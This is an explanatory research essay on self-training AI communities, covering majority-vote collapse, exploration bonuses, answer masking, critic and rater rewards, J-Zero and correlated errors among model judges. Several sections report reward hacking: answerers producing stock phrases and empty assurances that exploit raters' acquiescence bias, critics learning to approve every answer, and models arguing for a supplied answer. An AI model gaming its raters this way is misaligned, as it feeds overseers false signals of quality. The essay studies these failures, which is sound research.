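The first term moves the answers to a question towards that question's majority answer. It is small when N is large because each question gets only 1/N of the training. The second term comes from the shared parameter, which every question trains.

Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, and the model answers yes 60% of the time on half of them and 40% of the time on the other half. The drifts are +0.048 and −0.048, so the shared term is zero. Now suppose chance in sampling raises both probabilities by two points, to 62% and 42%. The drifts become +0.057 and −0.039, which average about +0.009, so the initial shift towards yes produces a further push in the same direction.

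The same kind of push shrinks when the model is confident. If its probabilities of yes start at 90% and 10% and both rise by one percentage point, the drifts become +0.067 and −0.076, which average to a negative number. With three samples, a shared push grows while the probability of yes is between 21% and 79%, and shrinks outside that range.

Whether the model collapses depends on a race. Each question's own drift eventually carries it out of the unstable range, but this takes longer when there are more questions. The shared push grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N, so a larger training set gives it more time. If it grows large enough to overturn the answers on the minority side, every question ends with the same answer. Ding's formula for the critical number of questions is

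N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F(a)])

- δ is the size of the chance push that starts the process.
- a is the model's initial confidence, measured as the size of its logits.
- F(a) is the drift at that confidence.
- F* is the drift at the edge of the unstable range, about 0.096.

For example, if λ is 0.1 and a is 0.5, which means probabilities of 62% and 38%, then F(a) is 0.058 and ln[F*/F(a)] is 0.514. In Ding's simulations, the effective value of the numerator was about 2.6, so the critical number is 2.6/(0.01 × 0.514), or about 506. The simulations with these settings gave 536.

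### Simulations and a small network

Those simulations included the random sampling that the formula leaves out. The initial majority was right on 80% of the questions, and yes and no were equally common. Below the critical number, accuracy stayed close to its starting level. Above it, the reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing. Near the critical number, runs with identical settings could have either outcome because of sampling noise.

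The formula also predicted how the threshold would change. Strengthening the coupling λ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the critical number of questions from 5,750 to 60. Raising the initial confidence increased it from 189 to 8,740. Making the batch 16 times as large only slightly more than doubled it. Models that started outside the unstable range never collapsed.

Ding then trained a small Transformer, the kind of neural network that language models use, to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. As in the language models, collapse became more common when there were more training questions and when the initial model was less certain.

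Ding tested the cause directly with a second version of the network. Swapping the two halves of the input always reverses the correct answer, so Ding ran the network on both orders and subtracted one output from the other, which cancels any bias towards yes. This version never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back, collapse returned, and once the bias was about as strong as each question's effect on its own answer, nearly every run collapsed.

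This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause the failure, but the theory is much less reliable for predicting outcomes. Predictions from measurements of the initial network were correct 71% of the time, no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse. One network started with almost no questions in the unstable range and still collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The connections between questions can change during training, and a network has more than one shared direction.

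Ding did not test pretrained language models. The theory explains why a threshold could exist between 128 and 512 problems, but nobody has measured the coupling in a language model and used it to predict that threshold.

The theory is consistent with Wilson and colleagues' result, since shared parameters can spread both good reasoning and a preference for 0 from one question to another. Ding's fuller theory includes a helpful coupling, in which becoming surer of one answer also makes the model surer of its existing answers to other questions. If this coupling is strong enough, adding questions no longer causes collapse. An open-ended community can't count on the coupling being that strong, and it would keep producing new questions on which its members are undecided.

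### Paying for rare answers

One remedy is to add a bonus to the reward for answers that appear in few samples. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how large the bonus must be. In a group of G samples, an answer that appears n times receives a bonus of c · ln(G/n), where c sets its strength.

In a group of eight that has almost collapsed, seven answers are "24" and one is "22". Each "24" earns 1 for agreement plus c · ln(8/7). The "22" earns nothing for agreement but receives c · ln 8. The "22" earns more if c · ln 7 is greater than 1, that is, if c exceeds 0.514. For a group of G answers in which only one differs, the threshold is 1/ln(G − 1).

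GRPO complicates this because it divides the rewards by their standard deviation. If the designer adds the bonus before the division, the threshold stays the same. If the designer adds it afterwards, the bonus must be larger because the division has already enlarged the agreement reward. In the group of eight, the standard deviation of the agreement rewards is 0.33, so the gap between "24" and "22" grows from 1 to about 3, and the threshold rises to 1.55. Hwang and Hwang put the threshold at about 1.4 for a model that is still undecided.

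They tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems from MATH-500, chosen so that the initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the initially undecided problems collapsed onto one answer. With c at 0.6 and the bonus inside the reward, at most 2% had collapsed by the end. Adding the same bonus after the division had no clear benefit, and 62% to 77% collapsed.

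With a bonus to prevent collapse, the trained model's single answers were right 36.5% of the time, barely above the 35.4% before training, while majority training without the bonus reached 48.1%. But when the models could make 32 attempts at each problem, the one trained with the bonus produced at least one right answer on 71.0% of problems, compared with 56.1% for the one trained without it.

Those extra right answers are useful only if something can pick them out. Hwang and Hwang used a separate model that scores the steps of a solution to choose one attempt out of 32. It chose correctly on 56.9% of the problems when the solutions came from the model trained with the bonus, 52.6% when they came from the model trained without it, and 60.3% when they came from the untrained model. So neither kind of training improved the results on this difficult selection of problems.

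The bonus can't correct a wrong majority either. Hwang and Hwang prove that, for a single question, any method of exploration that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities. If "24" starts out more likely than "22", the bonus can keep "22" in the samples but can't make it more likely than "24". Parameters shared between questions can change the order, but the bonus doesn't steer that change towards the right answer. Correcting the majority requires a signal that treats right and wrong answers differently, such as a verifier or trusted labels.

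Ding tried a related bonus that rewards balance across questions, so that the model can't answer yes to everything. It prevented collapse and preserved accuracy in the simulations. In the Transformer, it produced a balanced mixture of confident answers, but another shared direction took over and accuracy still fell to chance. A community's answers could therefore be varied enough to pass a check and still no longer have any connection to the questions.

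### Masking answers and rephrasing questions

In the sugar solution example, the working was right and only the final answer was wrong. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy for this pattern. The method still uses the final answers to calculate the reward, but leaves the tokens (pieces of text) inside the answer box out of the update. Training then has to raise the reward by changing the reasoning before the answer, rather than simply making a popular answer more likely.

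Ye and colleagues' full method also rewards each answer by the share of samples that agree with it, rather than all or nothing, and has the model add votes by comparing pairs of its own solutions. Even with these additions, training still collapsed when they removed the mask. They also tried masking only part of the update. Training stayed stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of their usual weight, gradually deteriorated at half weight, and quickly collapsed at three-quarters.

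Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, ask each question in two wordings and use the majority answer to one wording as the label for the other. This should make an answer less likely to be rewarded because of a quirk in the phrasing. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the method raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 89.8% with ordinary majority voting to 93.7%. On MATH-500 the gain was smaller, from 79.8% to 81.2%.

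Ye and colleagues compared the methods on nine tests of mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge. The table gives the average scores in percent.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Rephrased questions | Masked answers | Correct answers as labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.96 | 32.64 | 34.74 | 35.19 | 35.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.01 | 30.92 | 30.48 | 31.21 | 31.53 |
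| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.48 | 41.42 | 41.25 | 43.25 | 43.90 |

Masking performs best of the three methods without labels and comes close to training with correct answers. Rephrasing beats the ordinary majority vote on only one of the three models. In these experiments, the majority vote also improves two general-purpose models and an instruction-tuned one, whereas Rahman and colleagues found that it helped only models specialised in mathematics.

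Part of the difference may come from which version of each method the researchers reported. If a method later collapsed, Ye and colleagues reported its best version, which they identified using a validation set with known answers. A closed loop has no such set, and its reward can't be used to detect the collapse because it keeps rising throughout.

The differences were larger when Ye and colleagues trained for ten passes through the data. The majority-vote model ended with near-zero accuracy, and the model trained on rephrased questions gradually became uncertain, while the masked version remained stable. Masking is therefore the better-supported defence against this kind of collapse, although most of the evidence comes from models of at most 7 billion parameters trained on mathematics.

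Neither masking the answer nor rewording the question reliably corrects a sincere mistake. If B reasons that the hands of a clock meet once an hour, the answer "24" follows from that reasoning, and the reward can still reinforce the reasoning when the answer is masked. Rewording the question probably won't help, because B would apply the same false belief to both versions. Rewording also makes a collapse into answering 0 to everything harder to reach, but doesn't rule it out, because those answers would earn full marks under both wordings.

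### A different kind of model collapse

The term "model collapse" often refers to a different problem, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. Developers train a model on real text or images, train another model on data generated by the first, and repeat the process, and the models get worse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes this decline mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

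Models can lose rare facts even without a reward for agreement. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a fact, and the first model reproduces that frequency exactly. If it generates 500 documents, there is a 61% chance that none mentions the fact. In that case, a second model trained only on those documents can't learn it, and neither can any model trained on the second one's output. An agreement reward favours the majority, so it makes a minority answer less likely even if the sample is large enough to include that answer every time.

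Keeping real data alongside generated data largely prevents model collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when generated data accumulated alongside the original data instead of replacing them. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* describes other work in which adding new real data each round also prevented collapse.

A community that trains on its members' posts should therefore keep its human-written text. Keeping it wouldn't fix a reward for agreement, though, because that reward depends only on the members' answers. If most members answer "24", the reward still goes to "24".

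## Rewarding answers by other models' ratings

A rater model can score essays on the fall of the Roman Republic by reading each one and giving it a number, whereas majority voting can't score them because no two essays match. Rewarding answers by their ratings therefore works for far more of what an open-ended community would discuss. But it also trains the answering models to produce anything the rater mistakenly rates highly.

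The idea goes back to self-rewarding language models, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024. One model writes several answers to a prompt and scores them itself, and is then trained to favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) warn that this can reinforce the model's biases, because its own scores determine which answers it learns to imitate.

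### A small forum with critics

In CoMAS, their system modelled on online forums, Xue and colleagues split the work among several models. Each round of discussion has three steps:

1. A solver reads the question and the recent discussion, then proposes a solution.
2. A critic lists the solution's mistakes. The prompt asks for every possible error, because language models tend to agree with what they read.
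3. A scorer reads the solution and the criticism and gives a score of 1, 2 or 3. A 3 means that the solution is correct and the criticism is not valid. A 2 means that the criticism found only minor flaws, and a 1 means that it found a fatal one.

The solver is the answerer, and the critic and scorer split the rater's job. The system picks a model at random for each step, so every model plays all three roles. Later solvers can read the solution and the criticism but not the score.

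If the score is t, the rewards are

solver: (t − 1)/2  critic: (3 − t)/2

A score of 3 gives the solver 1 and the critic 0, a score of 2 gives each of them 0.5, and a score of 1 gives the solver 0 and the critic 1. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the solver and the critic can't both gain by praising each other. The scorer receives 0 if its score is in the right format and −1 if it isn't, so, as in Multi-Agent Evolve, it isn't rewarded for scoring accurately.

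Xue and colleagues used four copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 2,000 questions (600 on mathematics, 600 on programming and 800 on science). Each discussion lasted eight rounds, and the models saw only the last two. The questions all came from existing datasets, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen in a community that chose its own questions.

### One exchange in numbers

Xue and colleagues print part of a discussion about the length of a copper wire that weighs 22 grams and is 0.25 millimetres thick. Copper has a density of 8.96 grams per cubic centimetre, so the wire's volume is 22/8.96 = 2.455 cm³. Its cross-section is π × 0.0125² = 0.000491 cm², so it is about 5,002 cm long.

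| Solution | Criticism | Score | Solver's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.14 cm, from a radius ten times too large | finds the wrong radius but repeats 49.14 cm as the right length | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5,000 cm | objects to a unit conversion, then accepts 5,000 cm | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4,840 cm, from a wrong cross-section | gives the right cross-section but concludes that the wire is 2.38 cm long | 3 | 1 | 0 |

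The best answer earned half as much as one that was 3% too short. The third critic had found the actual error, but its conclusion was absurd, and the scorer dismissed the whole criticism. The first score was fair, but the scorer explained it badly, blaming the value of π.

The scorers were often wrong. Xue and colleagues compared the rewards with an automatic answer checker during training. Only 39.5% of the solutions rewarded as correct were actually correct at the start, and 50.1% after 30 steps. Over the same period, the models' accuracy rose from 38.4% to 45.8%, so a solution the scorers approved was only slightly more likely to be correct than the average solution. If these figures all describe the same solutions, the scorers at step 30 approved about 29% of the correct ones and 24% of the wrong ones.

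Xue and colleagues see the rising precision as evidence that the models improved because the rewards became more accurate, not through reward hacking. Some of the rise would have happened anyway, because when a larger share of solutions is correct, a larger share of the approved ones will be correct too, even if the scorer approves them at random. But a weak reward can still be useful. Wilson and colleagues showed in their work on majority labels that many wrong labels do little harm if their errors cancel out, and the same could be true of wrong scores.

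### What the training achieved

The researchers tested the trained models in four settings. In the first, a model answers alone. In the second, it answers several times and the most common answer counts. The other two are multi-agent set-ups, one in which models work through a problem in conversation (AutoGen) and one in which they debate. The table gives the average score over seven tests (in percent) and the average change after training (in percentage points).

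| Setting | Untrained | Self-rewarding | Majority vote | Debate training with an answer checker | CoMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 54.17 | −0.11 | +0.84 | +1.05 | +1.50 |
| Vote among several answers | 56.92 | +0.81 | +1.26 | +1.30 | +2.02 |
| AutoGen | 33.48 | +3.35 | −5.98 | +1.42 | +9.84 |
| Debate | 56.51 | +0.26 | +1.22 | +1.37 | +1.75 |

CoMAS has the largest average gain in every setting, beating even a method that had access to an answer checker. The comparison is a little unfair to majority voting, which doesn't work on the programming and science questions. Xue and colleagues gave it dummy rewards on those questions so that it could run.

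The large gain in AutoGen is probably in large part a recovery of accuracy that the untrained model lost when it answered through conversation. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the untrained model scored 84.0% when it answered alone and 52.6% in AutoGen. CoMAS raised the AutoGen score to 72.4%, still below the untrained model's score alone. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, already scored 87.4% in AutoGen before training, and its average gain there was only about 1.6 points.

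Most of the AutoGen gain didn't require a community either. When a single model played all the parts, its GSM8K score in AutoGen rose by 20.8 points, compared with 19.8 for four models. Its average change in the other three settings was close to zero, so the extra models seemed to help there. But four models also generated 16 times as many interactions as one, or about four times as many per model, and Xue and colleagues didn't separate the effect of more training data from the effect of more members.

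Mixing different models helped in most settings. Qwen paired with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained an average of 2.2 points on single answers, compared with 0.3 for two copies of Qwen. The mixed pair also did better in votes and debates, but in AutoGen it gained 6.6 points while the identical pair gained 9.8.

### Removing the critic or the scorer

Xue and colleagues also trained two simpler versions, and both performed worse on average than the untrained model. In the first, they removed the critic, so the scorer judged each solution directly. The average reward started at about 0.8 and fell as the scorers became harsher. In one exchange about a chemical reaction, the scorer gave the lowest score because of an approximation that wasn't in the solution.

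The second version removed the scorer. Several critics declared each solution correct or incorrect. The solver's reward was the share of critics who declared its solution correct, and the critics earned a reward for agreeing with one another. The reward rose towards its maximum of 1 because the critics learned to approve everything.

One question in this version asked for the voltage across a copper strip in a magnetic field. The solver answered 0.95 volts, which is the strength of the field, 0.95 tesla, with a different unit. The correct voltage is about 16 millionths of a volt. Both critics approved the answer. One of them first reported a calculation error, then redid the calculation, got 0.95 again and withdrew the objection.

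This second failure resembles the collapse under majority voting, but critics converge on a verdict rather than an answer. If critics are rewarded only for agreeing with each other, no policy earns more than calling every answer "correct". The zero-sum split prevents this by giving the critic a reason to object. It doesn't make the objections accurate, because a critic earns as much for convincing the scorer of a false objection as of a true one.

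The split also makes the reward useless for monitoring, because the solver's and the critic's rewards average 0.5 whatever the quality of their work. Xue and colleagues report that the rewards stayed around 0.5 and take this as a sign of stable training, but it isn't evidence of that.

### Learning to win approval

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) studied a simpler rating reward over a longer period. A rater reads a question and a model's solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is ln p, where p is the probability that the rater gives to "Yes". The reward is −0.11 if p is 0.9, −0.69 if p is 0.5, and −4.61 if p is 0.01. Firm rejection therefore lowers the reward much more than an increase from moderate to strong approval raises it.

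Training works much like GRPO, with groups of six solutions, but it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a large gap between two ratings has more effect than a small one.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base rated its own solutions to GSM8K problems, so the rater changed along with the answerer. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% without an answer key. A second model, trained the same way but rewarded for correct answers, improved at nearly the same rate.

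Most of that rise probably wasn't new mathematical ability, because Chu and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 87.0% on the same test. They allowed answers of up to 4,096 tokens and used a second model to recognise correct answers that a strict program would miss. Rentschler and Roberts limited training answers to 512 tokens and counted an answer only if a program could find it in a box at the end. The rating reward may mainly have taught the model to finish within the limit and put its answer in the box.

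When Rentschler and Roberts continued the training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and unrelated to the problem. Some repeated the final answer over and over, and others contained empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts suspect that these phrases exploit acquiescence bias, a term from survey research for the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

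In a separate comparison, the answerer's accuracy also peaked and then declined under two raters that stayed fixed during training, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3. A fixed copy of Qwen worked about as well in that experiment as one that changed during training.

The researchers then used four raters at once: the model itself and fixed copies of Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral-Nemo. The reward was the average of their values of ln p, so a solution that three raters wrongly rate highly still gets a low reward if the fourth gives it a very low rating. For example, if three raters give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the reward is −1.23, slightly lower than if all four had given it 0.3.

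Accuracy still collapsed with several raters. The reward was smoother than with one rater, but the answerer again found stock arguments that most of them endorsed. Stopping early would avoid the collapse, but choosing when to stop requires some problems with known answers. The only remedy that worked in the longer runs also needed answers from outside, because it involved showing the rater the correct answer to a small share of the problems.

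### What an answer key misses

Ratings can also reward things that an answer key can't measure. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the prompt during training. At test time they replaced it with the answer to another problem, to see whether the model would solve the problem or just argue for the number it was given. Training with an answer key taught the model to argue for the number, and so did training with a rater who was asked whether the answer was correct.

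They then asked the rater whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer, even if that answer didn't match the one supplied. The model trained with this reward scored over 80% when the prompt contained a wrong answer. In this case, a rater with no special knowledge of the right answers worked better than an answer key, because checking against a key doesn't distinguish an honest solution from a rationalisation that ends with the same number.

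Asking the rater a different question made the model more faithful to a text. The researchers trained one model with correct answers to reading questions, and another with correct answers plus a rating of whether the text supported the answer. On a test where the text contradicts common knowledge, the second model scored 70.4% and the first 61.8%. But the second model did worse on the ordinary reading tests, averaging 57.0% compared with 62.1% for the first. On one of them, DROP, it scored 24.2% and the first model scored 50.7%.

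### Why a fixed rater limits progress

Even a rater that nobody can fool might eventually stop being useful. Chu and colleagues describe this problem and credit the observation to G-Zero, a related system. A fixed rater can only move the answerer towards qualities the rater already recognises. Once the answerer is so good that the rater can't tell its better answers from its worse ones, the ratings no longer carry information about quality.

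But the ratings might not become exactly equal. A rater could still rate longer answers or a certain tone slightly higher, and GRPO magnifies small differences when it divides by the standard deviation. An answerer at the limit of its rater's ability might therefore keep changing in ways unrelated to quality.

The limit is also higher than it may seem, because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. Rentschler and Roberts found that the choice of rater mattered less than the choice of answerer, which fits the idea that weak models can sometimes judge work they couldn't produce.

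The obvious response, training the rater too, seems circular. If the asker, the answerer and the rater all start from the same knowledge, and the only data are their own outputs, it isn't clear how the rater would learn anything new about quality. Training it on its own ratings would just make it more confident in them. Chu and colleagues raise this objection and try to answer it with J-Zero.

### Pairs with a known order

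J-Zero has an asker, an answerer and a rater, which Chu and colleagues call the Challenger, the Solver and the Judge. Each round trains all three in turn. The asker learns to write questions on which the answerer gets low ratings, and the answerer learns to get higher ratings on those questions. The rater then trains on two kinds of answer pairs. In both kinds, the answers are ranked by how the models produced them, not by the rater's own scores.

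- **Role pairs.** The asker and the answerer both answer the same question, and the answerer's version counts as the better one. The reasoning is that the answerer has trained to answer well, while the asker has only trained to write hard questions.
- **Subtask pairs.** The asker splits a question into three to five smaller ones, the answerer answers each of them, and the asker combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the one the answerer gives in a single attempt.

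For the Rome question, A might divide the fall of the Republic into the loyalty of its armies, the conflict over land and the rivalry between its leading politicians. B would write about each in turn, and A would combine the three parts into one essay. The rater would then learn to prefer that essay to the one B wrote in a single attempt.

The rater learns from each pair through the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies rankings of players. If it gives the supposedly better answer a score of J⁺ and the other a score of J⁻, its loss is

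L = −ln [1 / (1 + e^(−(J⁺ − J⁻)))]

The loss is 0.31 when J⁺ is one point higher than J⁻ and 1.31 when it is one point lower, and training corrects the scores 2.7 times as strongly in the second case. Training therefore changes the rater most on pairs it appears to get wrong. This helps when the label is right, but if the rater ranks a pair correctly and the label is wrong, training pushes the scores just as strongly in the wrong direction.

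### How often the order was right

Chu and colleagues checked the labels with Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model from outside the loop. It read both answers in each pair, in both orders, and picked the better one. They counted how often its choice matched the label, leaving out ties.

In the role pairs, the answerer's version won 87.9% of the time in the first round. This rate later fell to about 66% but stayed above 60% throughout. Chu and colleagues attribute the decline to harder questions, on which neither model could write a strong answer.

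In the subtask pairs, the combined answer won only 21.1% of comparisons in the first round and less than half in each of the next two. Splitting up a question doesn't help if the answerer can't handle the parts. From the fourth round the combined answer won more often than it lost, and it eventually won about 70% to 80% of the time.

The rater's training pairs were split evenly between the two kinds, so about 55% of the labels in the first round matched Claude's choice, little better than chance. By the later rounds, the figure was around 70%. Which answer in a pair is better therefore depends on the answerer's ability as well as on how the models made the pair. A community with no outside judge would have no direct way to tell when the subtask pairs had become trustworthy.

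Role pairs could also reinforce flaws in the rater's scoring. The asker and the answerer start as copies of the same model, and the answerer gets better at answering by training on the rater's scores. If those scores rewarded stock phrases, the answerer would use more of them than the asker, and the role pairs would train the rater to score those phrases even higher. The win rates suggest that this didn't happen on a large scale during these ten rounds. The subtask pairs offer some protection because both of their answers rely on the answerer's writing, but the combined answer could still contain the phrases.

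The subtask pairs come closer to answering the circularity objection. Several attempts at small problems can produce an answer that the model would rarely find in one attempt, and the rater can learn from the difference. The new information comes from extra computation, much as a person can learn by working through a long calculation without being told the result.

### Ten rounds of improvement

The results are strong for two sizes of Qwen and weak for a Llama model. Each cell shows the average score before training, followed by the average after. "Checkable" tests have right answers or fixed rules, and "open-ended" tests cover tasks such as advice and creative writing.

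| Model | Checkable tests | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 44.91 → 54.38 | 9.58 → 20.81 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.67 → 58.55 | 13.23 → 23.41 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.13 → 46.02 | 16.97 → 17.32 |

The smaller Qwen model improved in each of ten rounds, while two earlier methods, R-Zero and G-Zero, peaked after two rounds. R-Zero rewards majority answers, so its reward isn't designed for open-ended tasks. It raised the same model's score on those tasks only to 12.66.

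Chu and colleagues repeated the training with a fixed rater to find out how much the changing rater contributed. The two versions scored similarly for three rounds, which isn't surprising given how poor the rater's first labels were. The version with the fixed rater then levelled off, as expected from the ceiling argument, and finished at 52.72 on the checkable tests and 16.37 on the open-ended ones. By this measure, the fixed rater accounts for about four-fifths of the improvement on checkable tests and three-fifths on open-ended ones.

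Both kinds of pair were useful. The open-ended score was 18.71 without the subtask pairs and 19.55 without the role pairs. A rater with 3 billion parameters instead of 8 billion gave slightly worse results on the checkable tests but better results on the open-ended ones, where the score reached 22.33. If a rater's ability limits the results, its size evidently doesn't reliably indicate that ability.

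The rater's own accuracy rose only a little, from 92.61% to 93.95%, on RM-Bench, a separate test of how well raters choose between answers. Most of the gain came from hard pairs, in which the better answer is plainly written and the worse one is more polished. Accuracy on those pairs rose from 85.08% to 89.85%. In the five-model example, a rater that improved in this way would be less likely to favour C's confident essay with the made-up quotation.

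Models that took no part in J-Zero's training graded all the open-ended tests. Their high ratings are better evidence of the answers' quality than high ratings from J-Zero's own rater, but they don't show that people would prefer the answers as strongly.

### The human preferences already in the rater

Chu and colleagues describe J-Zero as starting from zero data, but its rater is an already trained reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which anyone can download. The title of its creators' paper, *Skywork-Reward-V2: Scaling Preference Data Curation via Human-AI Synergy*, indicates that people helped prepare the preferences it was trained on.

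Human judgement therefore probably shaped J-Zero's standard for a good answer before the first round began. The rater already chose correctly on 92.6% of the RM-Bench pairs, and ten rounds inside the loop added only 1.3 points. The experiment shows that a community can build on a good rater, but not that it could create one by itself, since Chu and colleagues didn't train from a rater that lacked this background. They leave for future work a version in which one base model plays all three roles.

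They also used outside information to decide when to stop. For every method, they kept the last version before its average on the checkable or the open-ended tests began to fall. J-Zero's averages did not begin to fall within ten rounds, so this choice mattered less for J-Zero than for the methods whose averages did.

### Can models judge open-ended work?

A rater for an open-ended community would have to judge work that has no answer key and on which experts disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on one such kind of work, research proposals in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. A model reads two proposals and chooses the one it considers better. Its choice counts as right if it matches the preference of experienced researchers.

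The hardest part was getting the researchers to agree. Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, wrote the proposals, and four researchers scored each set individually. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread a proposal. The estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussions, and 68% for judgements made afterwards in which the researcher felt strongly confident.

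The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differ by at least two points out of five. Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers would match the labels on these pairs 77% of the time. For each proposal, they used the score of a randomly chosen researcher, who may not have read the other proposal in the pair. Agreement was 83% when the same researcher had scored both, but only 50 of the pairs could be checked this way.

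The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on about 55 of the 92 pairs (60%), while guessing would match 46 on average. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to 50%. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, so the results are weak evidence of which one judges best.

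Models may do better when the proposals address different research questions. Fable 5 chose correctly on 69% of 74 such pairs. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals addressed the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it. Such a rater might prefer an answer to the Rome question that keeps repeating the question's wording over one with a better explanation.

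The test favors people because it measures agreement with them and includes only pairs on which they were confident. A model that disagreed with the researchers might sometimes be right about which project would succeed. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

*TasteVal* (2026) avoids the first of these problems by scoring experimental designs on their results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the expert baseline, but it was designing experiments, whereas the models in *TASTE* were judging other people's choices of what to study. A community could therefore have members that do excellent research but no rater that can reliably recognise a promising proposal before anyone carries it out.

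## Why many raters can share one mistake

If one rater can't reliably recognise good work, a community could ask many raters and average their scores. Rentschler and Roberts tried this with four raters, and training still collapsed. Averaging cancels out mistakes only when they differ between raters, and language models often make the same mistakes.

### How many raters a panel is worth

Condorcet's argument for majority voting assumes independent errors, meaning that one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose E and a second rater, F, each misjudge 20% of answers. Both will misjudge 4% of answers if their errors are independent, but 20% if F always errs when E does.

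The correlation r between two raters' errors is 0 when they err independently and 1 when they always err together. If both raters have the same error rate p, the chance that both are wrong is p² + r·p(1 − p). With p at 0.2 and r at 0.3, that chance is 8.8%, more than twice the 4% for independent raters.

The same r determines how much a larger panel helps. Suppose each of n raters has errors with variance v, and every pair has correlation r. The variance of the sum of their errors contains v once for each rater and rv once for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

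v · [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m independent raters has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for yes-or-no votes. For 100 raters with r at 0.3, the formula gives an effective number of 100/30.7, or about 3.3. A thousand such raters also have an effective number of about 3.3, because it can never exceed 1/r.

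Real panels do no better. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) compared stock-market calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings of each item from the same model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) studied numerical estimates by 15 open models.

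| Panel | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 9 judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| 3 market forecasters (*Unanimously Bullish*) | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| 10 ratings by one model (*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*) | 0.50 to 0.93 | 1.07 to 1.81 |
| 30 estimates by one model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| 30 estimates by different models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.59 | 1.65 |

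Far larger panels aren't much better. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 judges supplied only about two effective votes.

Kohli's nine judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and their majority counted as the right answer. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge (71.8%). A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

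Ambiguous sentences explain some of this. People disagree about them too, and Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to only four to six independent raters on such tasks. But even where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent raters.

A model's repeated estimates can be independent and still share a mistake. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked models 529 Fermi questions, which call for a rough figure, and measured errors in powers of ten. After subtracting a model's average error on each question, they found that its remaining errors were uncorrelated. But the average error was large, and every estimate included it. Teams of 30 copies therefore reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the estimates had centred on the right answer, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

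### When every rater fails at once

The effective number of raters is a poor guide to how often they are all wrong together. Suppose every rater misjudges the same 5% of answers, and each independently misjudges 10% of the rest. Each rater is then wrong 14.5% of the time, and the correlation between any two is 0.31. By the formula, a hundred such raters are equivalent to about three independent ones. Three independent raters with that error rate would all be wrong on 0.3% of answers, but the hundred raters are all wrong on 5%.

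Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a milder version of this among 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. Seventeen shared failures are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but no method of voting could have solved those problems, because no model had the right answer.

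### Measuring similarity without counting right answers

Simple agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, mostly because both are right.

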